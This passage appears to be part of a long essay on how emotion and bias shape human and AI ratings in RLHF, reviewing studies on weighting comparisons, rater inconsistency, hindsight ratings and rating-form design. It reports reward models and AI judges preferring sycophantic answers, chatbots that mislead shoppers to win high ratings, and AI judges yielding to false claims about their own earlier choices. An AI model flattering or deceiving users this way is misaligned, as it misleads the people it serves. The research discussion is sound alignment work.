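A developer can also leave the rewards alone and trust some comparisons less than others. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, had an AI judge read each comparison, including the rater's choice, and estimate the probability D that a bias had influenced the choice. They turned this into a weight between 0 and 1:

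w = σ(k × (θ − D))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which the weight falls to one half, and k sets how steeply it falls. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a comparison with a D of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.98, and one with a D of 0.9 gets 0.02. The weight multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. When the weight is near zero, the formula predicts a nearly even split whatever the rewards are, so the comparison has almost no influence on the rewards.

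The judge assesses the answer that the rater chose. This matters because some questions mislead most people. In the best-known one, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate. Most think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Discounting every comparison about Linda would also discount the ratings of people who got it right.

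Horter and colleagues used two collections of such questions, one of 205 and one of about 30,000, and turned each question into a choice between the correct answer and the one a biased person would give. They then simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger collection, a model trained on these ratings in the usual way answered about 2% of questions correctly. The weighted version answered 67.6% correctly, compared with 42.4% for the model before this training, and its score on a general test of truthfulness did not fall significantly. On the small collection, the weighted version again did far better than the usual method, but its lead over the original model could have been chance because only 21 questions were left for testing.

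Most of these large gains come from the judge, which can overrule a majority of raters. If three raters choose the biased answer and one chooses the correct answer, the reward model will score the correct one higher once that single comparison has more than three times the weight of each of the others. The results depended heavily on how well the judge recognised each kind of bias. Compared with the usual method, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four kinds where it was close to guessing.

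Overruling the majority is acceptable in the Linda problem because anyone can check the logic. The AI judge's errors can also be checked. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases on which the judge was systematically wrong, then reversed its verdicts on those. They had no real raters and did not study feelings, so their experiment does not show whether an AI judge can recognise when a rater made a comparison while irritated or at the end of a long shift.

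In the quarrel, the judge could distort the result by mistaking unease for bias. If it counted each of the 30 uneasy raters from the earlier example as a tenth of a vote, approval would beat correction by 40 votes to 33. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model decide what people really prefer risks being paternalistic, but say they do so only where decades of psychological experiments have shown that people reason badly. No comparable body of research shows which feelings about a harsh message are mistaken.

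### Changing one feature at a time

The methods so far assume that the ratings are at fault. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models add faults of their own. It studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy.

For each question, a language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. Both answers in the pair had therefore been rewritten, and they differed mainly in that feature. In one pair, the sycophantic version began "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" For each feature, three people compared the answers in each of 100 pairs, and the majority preference counted. Four reward models and three AI judges compared the same pairs.

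The models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people, who slightly disliked the exaggerated versions. When a reward model prefers something people don't, part of that preference must have arisen during training. Removing all feeling from the ratings wouldn't necessarily eliminate that preference.

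The ratings showed some bias too, though. In a sample of the data used to train these reward models, when only one of two answers had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have turned mild tendencies like these into strong ones. People may also have resisted the exaggerated versions because the exaggeration was so obvious. And the majority view of three people is only a rough guide to what people in general think. Where opinion is evenly divided, even a perfect model would disagree with that majority about half the time.

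Sycophancy, the feature closest to an emotional reaction, didn't follow the average. People chose the flattering version about half the time. The reward models chose it slightly less often, and often in different pairs than people did. The AI judges chose it 75 to 85% of the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with extra training pairs. They took comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, added it to the losing answer, and kept the original winner. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, with the largest drops on vagueness and jargon, and their scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. On sycophancy, however, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The models had already favored flattering answers less often than people did, and the new pairs made them favor such answers even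 less.

This happened because the added feature always appeared in the losing answer, so the models learned that the feature was bad. A developer who only wants a model to ignore a feature could add it equally often to winning and losing answers, but getting the model to treat warmth as people do on reflection requires knowing beforehand which warm answers deserved to win.

Some researchers correct the reward model as it scores answers, without retraining it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) does this for length, paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks, since reward models can give higher scores to answers that begin "Sure!" These corrections are the least controversial, because few people would argue that an exclamation mark makes an answer better, but they remove very little of the effect of raters' feelings.

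### Replacing raters with principles and AI judges

If human ratings are too hard to clean, a developer might stop collecting them. In Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, an AI system compares answers using written principles, and its choices replace many human judgments.

An advantage of written principles is that anyone can read a rule such as "consider the interests of people who are absent from the conversation", object to it and propose a better one. Nobody can do this with a rater's irritation, because a file of votes doesn't show it. An AI judge also doesn't get tired and can apply the rule about absent people to every quarrel.

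An AI judge given a rule still applies it with habits learned from human writing and ratings. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, replacing people with AI judges would have increased the preference for flattery from about half to more than three quarters. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which companies have since replaced, and a written principle against flattery might have reduced the preference. Recent catalogues of judges' biases still include emotional tone. *BiasScope* (2026) describes how judges that favour a certain sentiment undervalue neutral but more accurate answers, and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) includes the same bias among those it tests. AI judges' ratings also change with the name on a text, as people's do.

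These habits can be harder to notice than human ones. Human raters disagree with one another, which shows a developer that a question is difficult. A single AI judge used for a million comparisons may have the same bias in all of them, and its consistency can be mistaken for reliability. Human reactions may also still affect the results indirectly. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the site began using reward models built on millions of its users' preferences as an additional way to rank models in July 2026. If those users favoured cheerful answers, the new rankings may favour them too, even though they require no new votes.

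One proposed remedy is to have the judge criticise its own verdict and decide again. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) includes tests of this remedy in which the wrong answers have invented citations or assertive wording and the correct ones are plain or hedged. Because the correct answer is known, the researchers can tell whether the second verdict is better. The quarrel has no known correct answer, so a changed verdict there may only have replaced one bias with another.

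AI judges with written principles can remove incidental emotions such as fatigue from the ratings, and they can make the standard public. Whether they also remove a liking for approval depends on the judge, and a developer can find out only by comparing the judge's choices with an independent standard.

### When training removes emotion that belongs there

Overcorrecting could leave a model unable to convey feeling where feeling is part of the message. Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, report that preference training already has this effect, even when nobody is trying to remove emotion.

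One study trained two small language models to summarise Reddit posts and news stories with a clear emotional tone, then measured how widely the tone of the summaries varied. The variance was 30 to 40% lower after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and 25 to 30% lower after a method that trains directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Before this training, a model might call a situation "deeply concerning", but afterwards it would state the facts neutrally. Three people read 50 pairs of summaries and rated their expressiveness at 3.4 on average before the training and 2.1 after it.

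If a man writes that his brother's death has left him unable to sleep, a summary that mentions only a bereavement and some insomnia omits the emotion, which is part of what he said. A rater who prefers a summary that conveys it is responding to accuracy.

The study is less convincing about the cause. Krasitskii and colleagues mainly blame the KL penalty. But the starting model's summaries were more emotional, so a stronger penalty should have kept the trained model's summaries closer to them. Instead, the variance fell from 0.210 in the starting model to 0.184 after training with a weak penalty and 0.073 with one four times as strong. They also say that the penalty accounts for about 82% of the suppression of emotional words, but their figures seem to mean that 82% of the penalty's own influence on those words was negative, compared with 58% of the reward model's. They also suggest that emotional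 words get less predictable rewards, so training discourages them as risky. But the usual training objective maximises the average reward, and unpredictability alone doesn't lower an average.

The flattening may therefore be real but wrongly explained. It also seems to conflict with Arena, where voters preferred cheerful answers to neutral ones. The tasks differ, however, because a chatbot's cheerfulness is its own manner, while the emotion in a summary comes from the source text. A developer who measured "emotional language" with a single score and subtracted it from every reward would treat the two alike, which might make the chatbot less gushing but would make the summary of the bereaved man's post even flatter.

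### Experiments that could settle the question

Incidental emotions are easier to test. A company could show the same pairs of answers to some raters near the start of a shift and to others near the end, in random order. Any systematic difference in their choices would come from the raters' condition or from practice, and giving breaks at random could tell those two apart. The company could then ask an AI judge to estimate which choices were biased, without telling it the time of day. If the judge identified the choices that fatigue had changed, weighting would work for at least one feeling. Otherwise, a record of the raters' hours would be more useful than the judge.

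Developers should compare the weight raters give warmth with the weight it deserves, as they should for a confident tone. An experimenter could write the same advice in a warm and a plain version and have raters choose between them. She could also give one version at random to each person in a group with a real problem, and later ask experienced mediators to compare the outcomes without knowing who read which version. If raters choose the warm version 60% of the time, they are giving warmth a reward of about 0.41 in log-odds. If the mediators prefer the results of the warm version 55% of the time, warmth deserves about 0.20. A developer should then subtract about half of the effect of warmth.

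The experimenter would have to repeat this for different kinds of question. The mediators might also favour the warm version 60% of the time when the questions came from grieving people, meaning all of its advantage was deserved, but see no difference on tax forms, meaning none of it was. Subtracting 0.20 everywhere would then take too much from the answers about grief and too little from those about tax. A correction could still work if the deserved share depended on the subject of the question, since a developer can identify the subject.

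The last step would be to train one version of a model on the original ratings, one on ratings with the whole effect of warmth removed, and one on ratings with only the undeserved part removed. If the third version gave people the best results on questions that weren't used to calculate the correction, feeling and quality would be separable enough for practical purposes. But if the deserved part varied unpredictably between quarrels that look alike in the data, no formula applied afterwards could recover it. Only the rater could say what she was reacting to, while she still had both answers in front of her.

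## Do raters judge better when they examine their reactions?

Raters can report what they are reacting to only if they have a reaction and can identify it. Sometimes they prefer neither answer and pick one because the task requires a choice. If they are then asked to examine their reaction, they may just make one up. A company therefore needs a way to tell which ratings express a preference before it asks raters to reflect on them.

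### Ratings with no preference behind them

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, partly to be cooperative and partly to avoid looking ignorant. The researchers call these answers non-attitudes. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings of AI answers are non-attitudes.

They place ratings on a spectrum. At one end are non-attitudes, which carry no information about what the rater values. In the middle are constructed preferences, which carry some. The rater forms these on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and might form different ones next week. At the other end are genuine preferences, which stay much the same over time and when the question is reworded. Ratings distorted by measurement errors, such as the rater misreading the task, form a separate category.

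To place a rating on the spectrum, a developer can show the same item on another day, reword it, or reverse the order of the answers. Ghafouri and colleagues searched public datasets for cases where raters had already seen repeated or reworded items. One dataset had 683 pairs of near-identical chatbot exchanges in which the same person rated both, and in 20% of the pairs the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One rater gave 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to an exchange in which a user says hello and the chatbot offers to help. In another dataset, people scored how harmful requests were. One rater gave 100 to a request for how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a request for the same thing in different technical language.

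Of 44 cases in which a rater changed her score for an identical exchange, Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement failures and one as a genuine preference that hadn't settled. Showing that a rater was inconsistent is easier than classifying the inconsistency. They separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences mainly by content, so they treat someone who wavers about a greeting as having no view, and someone who wavers about whether Kanye West is a good role model as weighing real considerations. That seems sensible, but it largely guarantees their finding that content predicts the category.

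The less consistent raters also saw less harm on average. Dropping the most inconsistent raters from the harm dataset flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. According to the paper's abstract, filtering shifts mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100, but in the analysis, 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent half of raters and the less consistent half. If both halves supplied equally many ratings, dropping the less consistent one would move the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

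Some of that gap may come from the scale. A rater who scores every worrying request between 90 and 100 can never give two of them scores 15 points apart, while one who uses the middle of the scale easily can. A consistency filter may therefore favour severe raters over those who make finer distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

### What a consistency filter removes

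A rater who is torn about the quarrel will also look inconsistent. She might choose the answer that corrects the user on Monday, when she is thinking of the friend, and the one that approves of the user on Thursday, when she is thinking of how hurt the user was.

Suppose each of 100 raters would choose correction over approval three times out of four. A company shows them the pair twice and keeps only those who choose the same answer both times. On average, about 56 choose correction twice, 6 choose approval twice, and 38 change their minds. Among those who remain, 90% favour correction, so the fitted reward gap doubles from 1.10 to 2.20. The filter removes the raters' doubt, which was accurate information about a hard case.

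Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks an answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth training on. A company can preserve that preference in its data by keeping both choices when a rater changes her answer, and excluding her only if she also does so in cases with an obvious answer.

Requiring agreement between raters also removes hard cases. *BenchPreS* (2026), a test of whether AI systems apply a user's remembered preferences in the right situations, kept only items on which all three raters agreed. It dropped cases such as an unusual layout in formal writing, which some raters found readable and others inappropriate. This is reasonable for a test, which needs clear right answers. In training data, the same rule would usually discard cases on which people disagree, because three raters drawn from a population that splits 60 to 40 all agree only 28% of the time.

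Consistency checks also miss stable biases. Repeating a comparison can expose a passing mood, but a rater who always enjoys flattery, or always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting", will pass.

### Scoring warmth and correctness separately

Rating warmth and correctness on separate scales deals directly with the ambiguity of "helpful". A rater who makes a single choice weighs the two against each other but leaves no record of how. With two scores, she can give the approving answer full marks for warmth and low marks for the correctness of its account of the friend. The developer then has to decide how much each score counts, and can decide differently for questions about bereavement and questions about tax forms.

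The scores may still influence each other, as when Hosking and colleagues' raters missed factual errors in answers with a confident tone. A developer who collects two scores should therefore use answers with known errors to check whether the correctness score reflects those errors.

### Reasons that come after the choice

Companies can also ask raters to give a written reason for each choice. Writing it may slow down a hasty rater, and it gives a reviewer something to check. This works only if the stated reason influenced the choice.

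In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The participants preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. They explained their choices by citing supposed differences between the stockings, and nobody mentioned position.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a similar experiment with AI answers. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs, and after half of their choices, a new page asked them to justify the answer they had selected. For each person, four of these pages secretly showed the rejected answer instead. The raters failed to object to 91% of the 200 substitutions. One rater had chosen an answer explaining that people came to link Lucifer with the planet Venus. The substitute claimed that Lucifer *was* a planet, and the rater praised it as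 specific and accurate.

This shows that people can produce a reason for whichever answer they are shown, so a reason written after the choice is weak evidence of what caused it. It doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, because the substitution came afterwards and the page no longer showed the two answers side by side. Some of the written reasons also fitted the answer the rater had first chosen. Wu suggests having raters commit to explicit criteria beforehand, but the experiment didn't test this remedy.

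AI judges have a related problem. Wu told 15 language models, calmly and falsely, that they had preferred the answer they rejected. DeepSeek-R1 accepted this in 1.5% of cases when the conversation still included its earlier reasoning, but in 51.7% when it included only its choice. When Wu instead reported their choice correctly but pressed them to reconsider it, half of the 13 models with clean data gave in at least 91% of the time. The models are a generation or more old, but a developer who plans to have AI judges explain their choices should run the same test on newer ones.

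### Strawberry jam

Analysing the reasons for a reaction before making a judgment can make the judgment worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste strawberry jams and compared their preferences with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they felt as they did before rating the jams agreed less with the experts than students who only tasted and rated them.

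A second study, with 243 students choosing college courses, tested two kinds of reflection. Some students analysed their reasons, while others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither.

The two exercises seem to impair judgment in different ways. People asked for reasons tend to name whatever is easiest to put into words, then adjust their preferences to match. According to JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, a teaching video on the jam study, introspection draws attention to features that stand out but don't matter. Evaluating many attributes makes the options look more alike. This is an argument against rating forms with a dozen separate scales, though two or three may be useful.

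One reply is that the experts may have been wrong, or at least that a student is entitled to like a jam that experts don't. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that a preference changed by reasoning might be better informed and less impulsive. But they judged choices by the students' own later satisfaction, not by expert opinion. Students who thought about their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less satisfied with it three weeks later than students who chose without doing so.

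It is less clear how far these findings apply to AI answers. The jam study was small, and most people have few words for the taste of jam. Faults in an AI answer are often easier to describe. Having to give a reason may lead a rater to notice that the approving answer about a quarrel never mentions how the friend felt, or that an answer about a medicine gives the wrong dose. But judging whether a sentence is kind or patronising is more like judging taste, and a rater who has to justify her view may cite the first guideline that comes to mind. The study of courses also suggests that giving reasons can impair judgment even when there are plenty of features to describe. Giving reasons probably helps raters find errors and omissions but makes them worse judges of tone.

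Reporting a feeling is also different from explaining it. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, Nisbett and Wilson held that people have access to what they feel but not to the mental process that produced it, and Wilson later admitted that their original claims went too far. If the milder version is right, a rater who reports annoyance is more believable than one who attributes it to the third sentence. The interviewer who mentioned the weather to students only pointed out a possible cause of their moods, without asking them to explain how they felt.

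### When reflection seems to help

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) offers more encouraging evidence. In one study, 21 people judged whether a character in a simple computer game about orchards behaved respectfully. A language model talked each person through a few examples, guessed which features the person was using, and suggested others to consider. Another model then read the conversation and predicted how that person would label new cases. Its balanced accuracy, a measure on which guessing scores 50%, was 68%, versus 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue. In another study, of nine people judging dilemmas for driverless cars, accuracy was 65% with reflection and 53% without.

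These results show that reflection made people more predictable, but not that it made them wiser, since the only standard was the participants' own labels. Participants gave those labels after the dialogue, and several had changed their idea of respect in response to the model's suggestions, so a model given those suggestions had an advantage in predicting their labels. The dialogue in the first study took 16 minutes on average, which is too long to repeat for every comparison, though a company could hold one with each rater before she starts work.

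### Rating an answer after its consequences

An answer can win a high rating by making the user too optimistic. If a chatbot falsely tells a shopper that a television has the 8K resolution he needs, he will be pleased with the answer until the television arrives. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluators rate an answer only after learning what happened when the user acted on it.

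Liang and colleagues simulated consequences because waiting for real ones is slow and sometimes dangerous. A language model played a shopper and decided what to buy. The simulation then revealed whether the item met the shopper's requirements, and an AI judge rated the conversation only after that. They trained one chatbot on these hindsight ratings and another on ratings given before the outcome was revealed.

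They then tested the chatbots on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, questioned one of the chatbots about three products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. In the table, the value of a purchase runs from −1 for an unsuitable product to 1 for the cheapest suitable one, with 0 for buying nothing.

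| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would see almost no difference between the chatbots. These results are the best experimental evidence that changing *when* people give feedback can improve it. But the participants judged better because they knew more, without examining their feelings. This suggests that a company should try giving raters more information before trying to make them more introspective.

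The quarrel has no checkable fact like a screen's resolution. A simulator could write the friend's likely response to whatever the user does next, and a rater who reads it might see the approving answer differently. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator removes the incentive to mislead, because the simulated outcome depends on what the user does and not on what the answer led him to expect. They are right about deception, but if the simulated friends forgive everything, training will favour advice that works only on simulated friends. A company would need to follow up some real quarrels to check the simulator.

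### Training raters and rewording the question

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether they could change how people choose between options without changing their goals. Participants compared short routes taken by a vehicle on a grid. Each move subtracted a point, each coin added one, and reaching the destination added 50. A person can judge a route by the points it has collected so far or by how far it departs from the best possible play. A route that picks up a coin while heading away from the destination does well by the first rule and badly by the second.

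They ran three main experiments, each aimed at both rules.

- **Showing the number.** They displayed each route's score under one of the rules, without telling people to use it. With about 40 people in each group, choices moved towards the displayed rule in both cases.
- **Training.** They taught people to calculate the score themselves. Choices again moved towards the rule in both cases, this time with ten people per group.
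- **Rewording the question.** They replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about immediate outcomes or one about good decision-making. Both shifts were small, and only the one towards immediate outcomes was statistically significant, with nine people per group.

Two follow-ups gave mixed results. In one, people trained in one game applied the simple points rule to a different game, but not the rule about best play, which requires more calculation. They also reported more trouble staying focused. In the other, which used a game with an element of chance, a question designed to encourage one rule significantly moved people towards a different one.

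Choosing between routes on a grid is very different from judging advice about a friend, and the study aimed to make people's choices fit an algorithm's assumptions, not to make them wiser. Even on the grid, a closer fit didn't always help. People trained in the points rule followed it more closely, but the reward function learned from their choices led to worse play than the one learned from untrained people.

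Still, the wording experiment bears on ratings of AI answers. A rater asked "Which answer do you prefer?" may report which one pleased her, while "Which answer would help him treat his friend fairly?" directs her to the answer's effect on the friend. Whoever writes the second question has already decided that fairness to the friend matters. A company that uses it should say so openly and let raters object.

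Regular contact gives raters the opportunity to examine their reactions. *MENLO* (2025), a project that rates how native-like AI answers sound in 47 languages, held two or three live question sessions a week for its expert raters. It also kept a shared log of unclear guidelines and surveyed raters after each task. Its developers credit these measures with improving the ratings. The sessions may help partly by correcting the company's guidelines as well as the raters.

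### Discussion and dissent

Developers usually collect each rater's judgements separately. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset with more than 6,400 contributors from 77 countries and regions, required three to five independent raters for each comparison. This prevents a persuasive rater from swaying the others, but it also means that raters can't point out what others missed.

If raters discussed the quarrel, someone who had once received such a message could show the rest which line was cruel and why. But the discussion might also reintroduce status reactions by rewarding whoever spoke most confidently or had worked there longest. A company can limit this by recording each rater's private choice before the discussion and again after it. On questions with known answers, it can count how many raters switched from wrong to right and how many switched from right to wrong. If 12 raters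 out of 100 correct themselves and 9 switch to a wrong answer, an hour of discussion has produced a net gain of three correct ratings.

Discussion tends to produce a single verdict, but a developer may prefer to keep the disagreement. In 2022 Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced jury learning, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe as a way to keep dissenting perspectives rather than reduce them to a majority label. A model learns to predict how each rater would judge an item, and the developer chooses which kinds of rater sit on the jury. In the quarrel example, the developer could give half the seats to people who have been on the receiving end. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also cite work by Davani and colleagues showing that models that preserved individual perspectives could outperform majority voting on subjective tasks.

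Jury learning's main attraction is that it makes the developer's choice of judges visible, but it doesn't show who should be on the jury. Its prediction of a dissenting rater's opinion also can't include anything the rater would notice only by reading the particular answer.

### Breaks, rotation and records

A company can also limit shifts, schedule breaks and rotate raters away from distressing material, none of which requires raters to examine their reactions. Treating raters decently is reason enough to do this, whatever the effect on the ratings.

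However, rotation could make the ratings worse. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the same workers may move between labelling harmful content and comparing AI answers, and that strain from the first task could carry over into the second. A worker who spends an hour on descriptions of abuse and then an hour on quarrels between friends has half the exposure she would have had without rotation, but she brings its effects to the second task. A break between the two tasks would be better for her and the data.

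To learn whether this happens, a company needs records of the time since the shift began, the previous task and the length of the last break. Outside audits lack these records. Collecting them is less intrusive than asking raters to keep a diary of their feelings, and their accuracy doesn't depend on how tired the rater is.

### What an employer can ask for

Most of these procedures assume that the rater answers honestly, but a paid rater may adjust her answers to suit her employer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the relationship as a moral hazard, in which good work takes effort from one side that the other can't observe. Two careful people may prefer different answers, so the company can't just mark a rater's choices as right or wrong. Instead, it looks for signs of effort, which raters learn to produce.

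If a company treats thoughtful remarks about feelings as a sign of effort, raters will write plenty of them. If it discards and doesn't pay for ratings from people who report irritation, almost everyone will report being calm. The data would then look cleaner, but it would still include ratings from irritated people.

In a possible example from Wu's experiment, nine participants described the substitutions in a questionnaire at the end, although they hadn't objected to any of them at the time. Wu takes this to show that people can be aware of a manipulation without resisting it, though these participants may have worked it out only later. But the study admitted only people whose previous clients had approved at least 95% of their work, and workers who depend on approval have a reason not to tell a client that his page is showing the wrong answer.

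Asking raters to correct their feelings is worse than asking them to report them. If a rater's anger conflicts with the guidelines, it may be what Jaggar calls an outlaw emotion, and the guidelines may need correcting instead. The company should therefore pay for every completed comparison whatever the rater reports, let her skip a comparison without penalty, and keep her individual reports from whoever decides on her next contract. It should also ask more questions about the answer than about the rater.

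### A rating form for the harsh message

The form below combines the best-supported steps. It records an initial choice before asking for any analysis, because of the jam study, and keeps both answers on screen throughout, because of Wu's substitutions. The last column gives the kind of evidence for each step.

| Step | What the form asks | Tested on AI feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before the answers appear | "What should a good reply to this user do?" | No. Wu recommends setting criteria first but didn't test it. |
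| 2. First choice | "Which answer would serve him better?" Options: either answer, "I'm torn", "I have no view". | No. Survey research shows that a "don't know" option changes responses. |
| 3. Separate scores | "From 1 to 5, how accurate is each answer about what happened? How fair to the friend? How warm towards the user?" | Partly. Hosking and colleagues' raters marked errors separately, but tone still affected the marks. |
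| 4. Reaction | "Mark any words that pleased, annoyed or unsettled you, or tick 'I can't say why'." | No. The support comes from the weather calls and from philosophy. |
| 5. Consequences | "Here is how the friend might respond after each answer. Which would you choose now?" | Yes, for shopping advice. Liang and colleagues didn't test quarrels. |
| 6. A few days later | The same pair again, with the answers in reverse order. | Yes, for detecting inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't show that it improves training. |

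The software would hide the models' names, as in blind rating, and log the rater's hours and previous task. The company would keep the choices from both step 2 and step 5, because it is informative if a rater moves from approval to correction after reading the friend's response. A developer could also test later whether first or second choices produce the better reward model.

Step 4 lets the rater leave a reaction unexplained, because a rater who must give a reason will give one even when she doesn't know why she reacted as she did. If she says she can't explain a reaction, a reviewer knows to look at the pair again.

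The form is too slow for routine use. If an ordinary comparison takes one minute and one with the form takes three, using the form for every comparison would triple the rating time. Using it for one comparison in 20 would add 10%. The obvious comparisons to use it for are those about personal conflicts and those on which raters disagree.

### An experiment to settle the question

An experimenter could randomly assign raters to four groups that compare the same pairs of answers:

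1. one group simply chooses;
2. one writes a short summary of both answers and then chooses;
3. one examines its reactions, using steps 1 to 4 of the form and then choosing again;
4. one reads the likely consequences and then chooses, with no questions about reactions.

The summaries in the second group should take as long as the self-examination in the third, so that extra time alone can't explain a difference between the two groups.

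In half of the pairs, the user would be mistaken about a fact. The other half would come from real quarrels between friends. For these, mediators would speak to both friends beforehand and judge which answer led to better results for people in similar conflicts, as in the proposed test of warmth.

An experiment would need only about 145 raters per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 65% in how often raters choose the better answer. This assumes that each rater makes 20 comparisons and that the correlation between judgements by the same rater is 0.05. If all the comparisons were independent, each group would need about 1,500 of them. The correlation multiplies that number by 1.95, the design effect.

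The experimenter should also train a reward model on each group's choices and test it against the mediators' verdicts. The usual check, how accurately the model predicts human choices, is not sensitive enough. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels in a training set, a reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

If the third group chose better than the second, examining reactions would be worth the effort. If only the fourth group improved, raters would need information more than introspection. The jam study suggests that the third group might also judge answers about facts better but answers about quarrels worse. In that case, companies should ask raters for reasons only when an answer contains something to check.

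Randomly splitting the third group in two would test whether the employer's power over raters changes the effect of self-examination. The experimenter would tell one half that their employer will read what they write about their reactions, and promise the other half that nobody at the company will see it. If self-examination improved ratings only in the group promised privacy, a company would have to give up the right to read what raters write to get the benefit.
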